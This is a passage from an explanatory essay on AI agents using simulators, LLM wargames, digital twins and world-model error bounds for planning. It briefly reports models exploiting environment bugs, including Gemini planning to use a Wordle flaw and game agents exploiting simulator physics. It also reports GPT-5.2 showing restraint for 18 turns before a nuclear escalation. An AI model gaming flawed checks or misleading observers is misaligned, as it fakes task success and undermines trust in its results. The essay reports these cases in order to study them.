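Feedback makes that decision harder. In system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that affect one another over time, people often start with a diagram of causes and effects. Each arrow has a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tests language models on extracting such diagrams from text and finding errors in existing models. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) warns that even published articles can present correlations as causes. An agent that builds its diagram from search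 results could repeat the mistake about the earthquakes.

One wrong sign in a causal model can reverse its prediction. If households fill their bathtubs when the water pressure drops, the pressure will drop further. A model with the wrong sign on the arrow from pressure to water use would predict that households use less water and the pressure recovers.

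## Simulating opponents and populations

The water company cannot use hydraulic equations to predict whether households will save water or fill their bathtubs. Planners have long used wargames to predict how people will behave, with participants playing the roles of those people.

### How a wargame works

A wargame needs players, moves and adjudication, which determines the results of those moves. Army Times traces the format to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, which trained staff officers with a Blue team, a Red team and an umpire.

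These games can also cover subjects other than war. In the water company's version, one player could run the company, another could play the households and a third could edit the local newspaper. The company asks people to use less water, the newspaper prints a story about a shortage, and the households start filling bathtubs. The umpire rules that a thousand bathtubs have taken 150 cubic metres out of the tank, and the next turn starts from that level. The players choose the actions, and the umpire supplies the next state, as a world model would.

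*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes quantitative games, which have fixed options and rules that determine the results, from qualitative games, in which players can propose anything they could do in real life and a moderator works out what follows. Programmers have automated quantitative games for decades, but they could not automate qualitative ones until language models could read a situation and write a sensible response.

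In a wargame, a language model can be a player or the umpire, and in either role the predictions come from the language model itself. It can also operate a conventional combat simulator, translating plain-English orders into inputs and the results back into English. Only this last use counts against premise 4, because the simulator is a world model outside the language model.

### Language models as players and umpire

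Hogan and Brennen's system, Snow Globe, could automate every stage of a qualitative game. The software gave each player a persona and a history of the game so far, then asked what that player would do. Another prompt instructed the umpire to combine the players' plans into a story of what happened next. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" produced events that no player had ordered.

In one test, the leaders of two fictional countries both wanted the same province. When both personas put avoiding war first, armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs. It broke out in 4 runs with one hawkish leader and in 14 with two. But the hawkish leaders were instructed to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war, so the result mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

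They also argue that this kind of umpire depends on hallucination, which causes trouble elsewhere, because adjudicating an open-ended game means inventing a plausible outcome. That may be fine for training, but anyone testing a plan that has to work the first time needs to know what would really happen, which may not be the most plausible outcome.

In *Position*, Matlin (2026) objects that in such games the same kind of model determines both what people attempt and what happens as a result. Suppose a model playing the water company's manager predicts that a polite letter will cut demand by a fifth. If the same model is also the umpire, demand in the game will probably fall by about a fifth. Matlin argues that nobody should use these games to inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

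NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested language models in several of these roles on 28 November 2025, in a game called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. When AI played the whole game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it assisted human players, it explained the rules well but was less accurate at carrying them out. The organisers then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them significantly better and gave significantly clearer rulings. The centre gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Still, the obvious next step is to have a program apply the rules instead of the language model.

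### A translator for a combat simulator

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a Maryland research centre that works for the US military, has done this with an existing simulator, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), which models weapons platforms and the battles they fight in. Normally an analyst writes down how each platform should behave, codes this into AFSIM and studies the output. The laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* reports that a language model could take over the analyst's part. The team built a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a model, and got a new scenario running in less than two weeks.

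The laboratory's GenWar project now has two main tools. GenWar TTX provides the digital setting for a tabletop exercise, along with AI agents that play advisers or enemy leaders. GenWar Sim connects the players to AFSIM. A player types an order to attack in one place and defend in another, software passes the order to the simulator, and AFSIM's physics-based models determine the result. If the result looks wrong, the players can go back a turn and try something else.

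GenWar Sim returns a ruling in about a minute, according to *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, an article from the defence trade association AFCEA. Traditional simulation studies take months but go into much more detail. Kevin Mather, who leads the lab, told Army Times that the output offers "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up human learning but are not the answer. These percentages are the developers' impression, not a measured accuracy.

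AFSIM can calculate the outcome of an enemy attack, but a person or a language model still has to decide whether the enemy attacks. Mather told AFCEA that the "much harder question" is how well language models can replicate a real adversary. He thinks it is slightly easier, though still hard, to find out whether they can replicate the people who usually play the adversary in exercises.

### An AI Russia in the Arctic

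*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025 to find out how convincing an AI adversary could be. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and an off-the-shelf ChatGPT model played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a naval escort.

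The model's prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and set a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In each of the game's five turns, the model had to weigh these and produce a single national decision. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged whether its behaviour was believable.

They found it coherent and often awkward to deal with. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The allies split over whether to keep pushing or back off. An agent planning for NATO could have learned that the alliance might split over a boarding, which is useful even if the real Russia would have done something else. Even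 a simulated opponent that predicts unreliably can help an agent choose what to model.

It had several faults as a source of predictions. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime treaty that does not provide for one, an error the Latvian attaché noticed during play. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The experts also thought it was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, whereas they expected the Kremlin to engage in brinkmanship and care about humiliation. Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which penalised escalation and described institutions but not Putin's personality.

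Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better prompts will ever be enough to simulate human players, because people are influenced by grudges, favourites and faulty memories. Cohen offers no measurements. A simulated leader doesn't need to hold a grudge to predict the move of a leader who does, but the simulation needs information about that grudge.

The AI also seemed to keep up its pressure regardless of what NATO did, which is a more serious fault for planning. Planners rehearse to see how an opponent's response changes with the plan, so an adversary that responds in much the same way to every plan can't help them choose between plans, even if it acts in character.

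The exercise had no human team playing Russia for comparison. The judges rated plausibility, since nobody can observe what Russia would have done. Wolfe acknowledges that validating the accuracy of such behaviour is "inherently difficult".

### The nuclear games and their critics

The best-known games among language models are in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent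 an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models, but with one it escalated sharply and won six out of eight.

In the *War on the Rocks* essay *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that treating such games as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to find out how people make decisions under pressure, while a game among language models produces data about language models. They also think the escalation is easy to explain, because models learn a distorted picture from their training data. Classic writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve,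 and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. They accept using language models to write scenarios, suggest an adversary's likely responses to human players, check whether a move is plausible and analyse the notes afterwards.

Payne partly agrees. The paper describes the results as a window into machine psychology and argues that such simulations can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The tournament had no human players, but the paper cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared older models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on the wording of the scenario.

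League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, respond to both sides with their own games. Two nuclear powers with an old border dispute faced a crisis, and AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again when the designers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives of a game, rather than the training text, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they say they can't tell which difference mattered.

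Whatever the cause, the simulated leader's behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. The AI Russia was penalised for escalation and was cautious. GPT-5.2 was mild until it was given a deadline, and League and Dawson's players found ways out until one of them was given an objective. To predict a real government's behaviour, a planner would have to know its goals, deadlines and fears before writing the prompt, and these are often uncertain.

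The criticism is weaker when the opponent is a language model or takes advice from one. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne notes that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. An agent that expects to face other AI agents can treat games like these as direct evidence about them, provided it simulates those same agents.

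More comparisons with people may be coming. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that US Marines and other service members will play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament should show how people fight an AI, but not whether the AI behaves as a particular country would.

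### Digital twins of real people

Predicting how a population will respond looks easier than predicting what a president will do, because individual quirks can cancel out and researchers can check a language model's answers by asking the same questions of the real people it simulates. If the model has detailed information about a specific person, researchers call it that person's digital twin.

Early results looked good. One study built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, reached a similar 88 per cent.

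In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder test. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. The twins, based on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

Accuracy is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1/6 and the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation across people, calculated separately for each outcome, shows whether the people who gave high answers had twins that gave high answers.

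| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The accuracy column shows why earlier results seemed impressive. A model with no information about any individual scored 0.734, and adding 500 answers barely raised the score. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

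The twins were not much better at predicting averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would give a similar error. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

There is little evidence so far that a stronger model would do better. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 did best overall. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark, Psych-201, on which post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant) systematically made models behave less like people. Training an assistant to be knowledgeable and reasonable may make it worse at imitating someone who is neither. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, twins tended to give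 the right answer when the people they were imitating didn't.

People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. In the same research, the twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had read about the classic experiment. If so, the twins were repeating a recorded result, which is not possible for the unrecorded actions that premise 2 is about.

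### Realistic answers, wrong effects

The water company needs to know how much a letter asking households to save water would change total use, not how much each household uses. The average treatment effect measures this change per household. It is the average use among households that get the letter minus the average among those that don't.

Suppose the average household uses 400 litres of water a day without the letter and 380 with it, so the letter reduces use by 20 litres. If simulated households use 410 litres without it and 350 with it, both figures are within 8 per cent of the truth, but the simulated reduction is 60 litres, three times the real one. Conversely, a simulation that overestimates every household's use by 100 litres, with or without the letter, still gives the correct effect.

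*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this with data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The original researchers had tried 11 ways of changing people's attitudes to climate change, such as telling them what most scientists think or having them write a letter to a future generation. They measured belief, support for policies, and action, using a tedious task that earned real trees. Li and Ji had three small language models predict each participant's responses from the participant's profile and the text they had read.

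On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two standard regressions fitted to human data. The gap was wider for average treatment effects, where the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. Across countries, a simulation's accuracy on individual answers was almost unrelated to its accuracy on treatment effects (the correlation was 0.10).

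Matching individuals more closely could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added answers from similar people to the prompt, the individual errors shrank, but the errors in the effects grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of action, they rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which made the model reason from a person's values to beliefs and then to actions, cut the average error in the effects to between 5 and 6 points. Someone with only ordinary survey data could not have known that this prompt was better.

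Predictions of what people would do were much less accurate than predictions of what they would say. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing the task was only 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, so the simulation overstated how closely people's actions followed their beliefs. Li and Ji also rewrote some of the texts to argue the opposite position. The predicted attitudes shifted accordingly, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. The simulated people, like the AI Russia, behaved believably but did not respond properly to what had changed.

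All three models were small and are now old, and the study covered only climate psychology. The study also cites work in which simulations got the direction and ranking of effects right but exaggerated their size, much as models did in the Freeciv experiments. The water company could therefore use simulated households to narrow twenty draft letters to three, but it shouldn't use them to calculate how long the tank will last.

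### When the planner agrees with itself

Suppose the water agent drafts a letter and estimates an 80 per cent chance that it will work. It then polls a thousand simulated households, and most answer that they would use less water.

If the households were a separate source of evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, their answer would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2, or four, raising them from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94 per cent. But if the households run on the same language model as the agent, they will tend to approve of the letter for the same reasons that the agent wrote it, and might well do so whether or not the letter would work. In that case their answer doesn't change the odds, and the agent's estimate should stay at 80 per cent, though it may mistakenly report 94 per cent.

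Detailed personas don't solve this. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 of the scale from those of the people they were meant to represent, but by only 0.175 from those of the bare model, which had no information about anyone. A thousand twins are therefore largely one model answering a thousand times. The consultancy blog Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) welcomes running a wargame thousands of times to see the full range of outcomes, but if the same model plays every part, more runs only give a more detailed picture of the outcomes that model tends to produce.

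In one scenario of Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Had it used that game to rehearse a strategy of restraint, it would have concluded that restraint keeps a crisis under control. In the same scenario against Claude, the crisis escalated to nuclear use and ended within 19 turns. Claude won all three games that the two models played against each other without deadlines. Claude often went further than it had announced. This was a deliberate strategy, but GPT-5.2 attributed it to poor self-knowledge, an error Payne calls projection.

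Using another company's model as the opponent should help, as it would have helped GPT-5.2. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Li and Ji tested three models, each from a different company, and all three looked realistic but got the effects wrong. AFSIM and EPANET are better checks in this respect, because their equations didn't come from a language model.

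### Opponents who adapt

People can find out about a plan and change their behaviour because of it, and then the conditions under which the simulation was tested no longer hold. A pipe doesn't react to plans, so a hydraulic model that has predicted its pressure correctly a hundred times will probably do so again as long as the pipe stays the same.

Suppose the company's simulated households have predicted demand to within 2 per cent in ten past dry spells. The company now plans to supply the hospital district through the old pipe during a 25-hour repair of the main. The tank's 600 cubic metres should last 30 hours, as before. But news of the plan leaks, and a thousand households each store 150 litres in the bathtub, which takes 150 cubic metres out of the tank. The remaining 450 last 22.5 hours, so the district runs out of water before the repair is finished. The earlier predictions were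 accurate, but nobody had told the households in any of those dry spells that their taps might stop.

An opponent who wants the plan to fail is worse, because it may build up a misleading record on purpose. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns against Gemini as a deadline approached. On the last turn, Gemini noted that its opponent regularly did less than it threatened, and predicted a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule then turned into all-out nuclear war. A simulator that always predicted restraint would have looked reliable for 18 turns, then failed on the turn that decided the game. Payne doesn't claim to know whether GPT-5.2 intended to deceive, but the effect on Gemini's forecast was the same either way.

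In another game that ended the same way, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. More generally, the models forecast each other fairly well in games without deadlines but could be badly wrong when a deadline changed the other side's incentives.

If the planner uses a commercial language model, an opponent who knows or guesses which one can give that model the same scenario, see what the planner probably expects, and do something else.

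A planner can sometimes avoid predicting the opponent by choosing a plan that works acceptably against every response. Game-playing programs do something similar when they assume that the other side will find its best move. This works in chess because the rules determine every legal move. Against a real opponent, the planner has to list the possible responses itself and may miss some. Matlin includes "failure of strategic imagination" among the ways language-model wargames go wrong.

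The company could instead test its letter on fifty real households, and Li and Ji recommend small pilot studies of this kind. But those households can tell their neighbours about the letter, and a rival government that notices a rehearsal will start preparing for the actual operation.

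## Checking a simulator before relying on it

A simulator that is right about almost every step can still be wrong about a long plan. Suppose the water agent's simulator predicts the correct next state 98 per cent of the time, and a plan has 50 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error-free rollout is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require an accuracy of about 99.8 per cent on each step.

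### When errors grow and when they cancel

An error at one step becomes part of the input to the next, which is why researchers call the problem compounding error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the system itself tends to shrink differences between states. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After H steps, the total error is at most

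ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

Over 50 steps, this comes to about 10ε if L is 0.9, 50ε if L is 1, and 1,164ε if L is 1.1. L is below 1 for a tank with a float valve, because if the simulator puts the water level too high, the simulated valve lets in less water and the level drifts back towards the correct one. L is above 1 when households fill their bathtubs because their neighbours are filling theirs.

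Errors can also cancel. If the simulator's estimate of demand is off by 1 cubic metre every hour, but is as likely to be too high as too low, the total after 50 hours is typically off by about 7 cubic metres (the square root of 50). If the estimate is always too low, the total is off by 50 cubic metres.

Other errors make no difference to the decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a planner still picks the best option if that option leads by more than twice the largest error in any option's predicted value. In the earlier two-pipe example, the old pipe seemed to lead by 3.4 metres of pressure. Errors of up to 1.7 metres could not have reversed that order, but the rust made the prediction for the old pipe wrong by 6.8 metres.

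The assumption that errors are independent is rarely right for a program, which tends to repeat the same error. A simulator might score 98 per cent because it mishandles a single valve that operators use in 2 per cent of steps. Its rollout would then be accurate for any plan that never uses the valve, but would go wrong the first time a plan used it.

Replanning from fresh gauge readings, as described earlier, limits how much errors compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among several methods that reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) shows how an error can persist without such correction. The researchers inserted a made-up fact into a predicted state. It kept distorting the results when the model fed each prediction into the next, but its effect faded when the model reasoned to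 the later state without reusing its own predictions as inputs.

### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how far a wrong simulator can mislead a planner. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it for a world with N states, fixed rules and an agent that can always see which state it is in. The simulator has the same states and actions as the real world. Every transition probability in it, and every average payoff, is within α of the real one. To predict the payoff of a T-step plan to within ε, it is enough for α to be no larger than a constant times

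(ε / (N × T × G))²

where G is the largest payoff possible over T steps. When the payoff is an average per step, a plan twice as long needs a simulator about four times as accurate. (That version covers only plans whose average payoff has settled down by step T.)

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived a version that is easier to apply. Suppose the simulator misplaces at most a share p of the probability at each step. If a pump really starts 95 per cent of the time and the simulator has it starting 97 per cent of the time, p is 0.02. After t steps, the simulated and real distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − p)^t. For a plan that either works or fails at step H, it follows that

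|predicted chance of success − real chance| ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^H.

With p = 0.02 and 50 steps, the limit is 0.64, so a plan with a predicted 90 per cent chance of success might really have a 26 per cent chance. With p = 0.001, the limit is about 0.05.

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds that reaches their bound on total payoff, which proves that the bound can't be tightened. In one world a good state lasts forever, while in the other each step carries a small chance of falling permanently into a bad state. The worst case for a simulator is therefore a small error about something irreversible, repeated at every step, and most errors do less damage than that.

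The lemma also requires the simulator to be accurate in every state and for every action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a simulator's worst-case error is hard to measure in practice. An agent can easily measure average accuracy over a sample, but a simulator that scores 98 or even 100 per cent can still fail completely in a state that the sample missed.

### A perfect score and a missing rule

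*When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a July 2026 paper by Javier Aguilar Martín, measured the harm such a gap can do. The experiment used a chess-like game on a 25-square board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added one rule, that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. This rule decided about 2.5 per cent of games between random players, who usually blundered into an earlier ending, but about half of the games between competent players.

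GPT-5.4-mini then wrote simulators from a rulebook that left out the new rule and a sample of 40 random games. A simulator passed if it correctly predicted every step in its sample. Nine of 20 simulators passed, and none of their samples contained a game that the missing rule had decided. All ten simulators whose samples did contain such a game failed.

The states where the rule applied decided games, but they made up less than 1 per cent of the states the planner visited during its search, so a simulator without the rule was also over 98 per cent accurate on the visited states.

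To measure the effect of the missing rule alone, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written simulator that was correct in every other respect. A planner using this simulator won 40.4 per cent of 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules, counting draws as half a win. The baseline, with the full rules on both sides, was 49.5 per cent, so the missing rule lowered the win rate by 9.1 percentage points. The drop was larger, at 15.4 points, for the nine simulators that the language model had written, probably because they had other small faults as well.

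### How many tests are enough

The chance that a test will miss a rule is easy to calculate. If a random game triggers the rule with probability r, it fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all fail to trigger it with probability (1 − r)^N. When that happens, the faulty simulator passes and the planner pays the play cost. So, for a simulator that lacks the rule,

expected harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

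where "rarity" is r (confusingly, a smaller number means a rarer rule). The table uses the measured play cost of 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points of win rate.

| How often random play triggers the rule | Test games | Chance of missing it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20 | 60% | 5.5 points |
| 2.5% | 100 | 8% | 0.7 points |
| 0.1% | 20 | 98% | 8.9 points |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 8.2 points |

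For the rarer rule, reducing the chance of a miss to 8 per cent would take about 2,500 games. Extra testing is easy in a board game but much less practical when each test is a day of the water company's records, since 2,500 days is almost seven years.

The formula treats the play cost as a constant, which was roughly true in this game but may not be elsewhere. It also does not estimate how likely a simulator is to lack a rule. If a plan cannot be retried, a missing rule might forfeit the plan's whole value rather than nine points, and the expected loss in the last row of the table would then be 90 per cent of that value.

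### Finding the fault without fixing it

To fix this, Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing the language model games that the rule decided. The test score then fell below 100 per cent, which revealed that something was wrong, but the model still didn't work out the rule. It failed with 54 real examples and 12 rounds of revision, and in all 20 attempts when each round drew 200 new games. A larger version of GPT-5.4 failed in the same way.

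Part of the problem at first was that the error messages left out the correct final scores. Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and ran 12 more attempts. In nine, the model repaired everything except the missing rule, and in the other three the whole program got worse. Yet when the rulebook included the rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

This seems to conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where agents worked out the rules of games that came with no instructions. The models here were older, which may explain some of the difference. They may also have trusted the rulebook. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatched endings but concluded that its program already agreed with the specification and left the program unchanged. An agent that has found an authoritative manual for the pipe might dismiss an odd pressure reading for the same reason.

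Choosing better tests did help expose a related fault. Aguilar Martín designed Beacon, a game in which each player must make eight safe moves and then guess a hidden fact about the opponent. A random player has an even chance of surviving each move, so only one random game in 65,536 reaches the guess, but competent players always reach it. Aguilar Martín then built a simulator that inferred the hidden fact wrongly, but only in the final round. The simulator made no errors in 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, yet a player using it lost all 1,200 matches.

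Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. But that planner used the correct rules, and the test compared the simulator's answers with the correct ones. The water agent can find out which simulated states its plan passes through, but it has no correct answers for water running backwards to check the simulator against.

### Plans that exploit the simulator

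A planner searches for plans that score highly in the simulator, so it may choose one that scores well because the simulator is wrong in that plan's favour. This is called model exploitation.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from across machine learning. In one, from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and could make half-formed fireballs disappear. It scored well in the simulation, but the trick relied on errors in the network and would not work in the real game.

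Hand-written physics has similar gaps. In a hide-and-seek game built in MuJoCo, the engine used in several of the robotics experiments above, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulation let them move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls.

Language models also exploit faults in their environments, and sometimes recognise that they are doing so. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a project for studying this kind of cheating, records Gemini 3.1 Pro playing the word game Wordle in software that mistakenly padded short guesses with the secret word. In its reasoning, Gemini called this "a critical flaw" and planned to use it. An agent that can recognise a bug, as the *Doom* controller could not, could also reject any plan that depends on one, provided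 that it is trying to get a real result rather than a high score.

### The optimiser's curse

A simulator with no major bugs will still overestimate how well the plan selected by a search will work. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the best-scoring option will on average turn out worse than its score, even if every score is unbiased, because the highest score tends to belong to an option that was overestimated by chance.

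Suppose the water agent uses a simulator to score 100 valve schedules, each of which would actually deliver 21 metres of pressure to a hospital that needs 22. The simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. On average, the prediction for the best-scoring schedule will be about 2.5 metres too high, which is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The agent therefore picks a schedule with a predicted pressure of about 23.5 metres and wrongly concludes that the hospital will have enough pressure. If the agent scored 1,000 schedules, the best prediction would rise to about 24.2 metres, but the actual pressure would still be 21.

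*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the chosen option from choosing the wrong one. Here all 100 schedules are equally bad, so the agent loses nothing by picking one over another, but it should not have gone ahead with any of them. Both problems shrink when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the true values are equal, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average. If they are 3 apart, the score is 0.07 too high on average, and the planner picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

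An agent can correct for this if it knows roughly how noisy its scores are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when the options have no error in common:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across all the options, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum from before, about 2.5 for 100 options. Suppose the schedules' true pressures and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Then σ is 1.41 metres and h² is one half, and the winner's score is about 1.8 metres too high. Its true pressure is also about 1.8 metres above average, so the search was worth doing, but the agent should halve the winner's apparent lead over the average.

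The correction assumes that the errors behave like noise. But a simulator's errors are often largest for plans unlike anything in its data, and an extensive search is more likely to select such plans. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is highly accurate on its data but wrong about the treatment it recommends, which has no effect.

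Lobel and Parr prove that when a search of this kind picks the best plan according to the simulator, that plan falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the simulator's largest error in valuing a plan. For 50 steps and p = 0.001, this bound is about 10 percentage points of success. For p = 0.02, it is more than 100 points and so provides no guarantee.

### Held-out tests

The easiest check is to test the simulator on records that were not used to write it. Aguilar Martín proves that if a finished simulator passes all N independent tests, then with 95 per cent confidence it would fail fewer than about 3/N of tests of the same kind. If it passes all of 300 tests, for example, its failure rate is probably below 1 per cent.

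The guarantee covers only situations that arise as often in the plan as in the tests. In Leduc, a small poker game, competent play could in the worst case reach a faulty part of the simulator 6,561 times as often as random play does. For an unprecedented plan, the ratio may have no limit. Holding back more of the water company's logs for testing would not help, because none of them cover reversed flow.

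Some checks don't require records. For example, the water entering a pipe must equal the water leaving it plus any change in the amount inside, so a simulator that violates this rule is wrong. But a simulator can pass this check and still leave out corrosion, because water is also conserved in a simulated pipe that never splits open.

### Rival models

An agent can also build several simulators and distrust any plan on which they disagree. Averaging their scores weakens the optimiser's curse. With four simulators that have independent errors, the overstatement for the best-scoring of 100 equally good schedules falls from 2.5 metres to 1.25.

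Simulators written by the same agent are unlikely to be that independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of even a thousand simulators would overstate the best schedule by about 1.8 metres. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) used 100 learned models, where an earlier method used five, and notes that such a group measures uncertainty well only if its members are diverse.

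Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. In small follow-up tests, Aguilar Martín gave the incomplete rulebook to Claude Sonnet and to the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. Both wrote simulators without the missing rule, as GPT-5.4 had. All three simulators would therefore have given the same wrong endings for those games.

### Small real trials

Opening the valve briefly, as suggested earlier, can reveal a gap in the simulator that neither held-out logs nor rival models would expose.

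Kearns and Singh show how an agent can combine trials with a partial simulator. They call a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results. They prove that either some plan does nearly as well as the best possible one while staying among known states, or some plan has a reasonable chance of soon reaching an unknown state, where the agent can learn more. By alternating between the two kinds of plan, the agent eventually performs almost as well as possible, and the number of trials needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

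That procedure can be a bad guide when a trial might do permanent damage. In the version where earlier payoffs count for more, the guarantee covers only how well the agent can do from the state its experiments have left it in. An agent that split the pipe while learning could still satisfy the guarantee by doing as well as possible with the pipe split.

Small trials also miss rare failures. If the pipe splits in 1 per cent of reversals, a single trial has a 99 per cent chance of showing no split, and the agent would need about 300 trials without a split to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 per cent. Even then, brief trials could not rule out a fault that develops slowly.

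## Deciding when to simulate and acting on the result

A simulator that passes every check still does not help an agent that never runs it or misreads the result. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem separately from simulator errors. In half of the tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so inaccurate predictions could not have caused the agents' failures.

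### A perfect simulator on request

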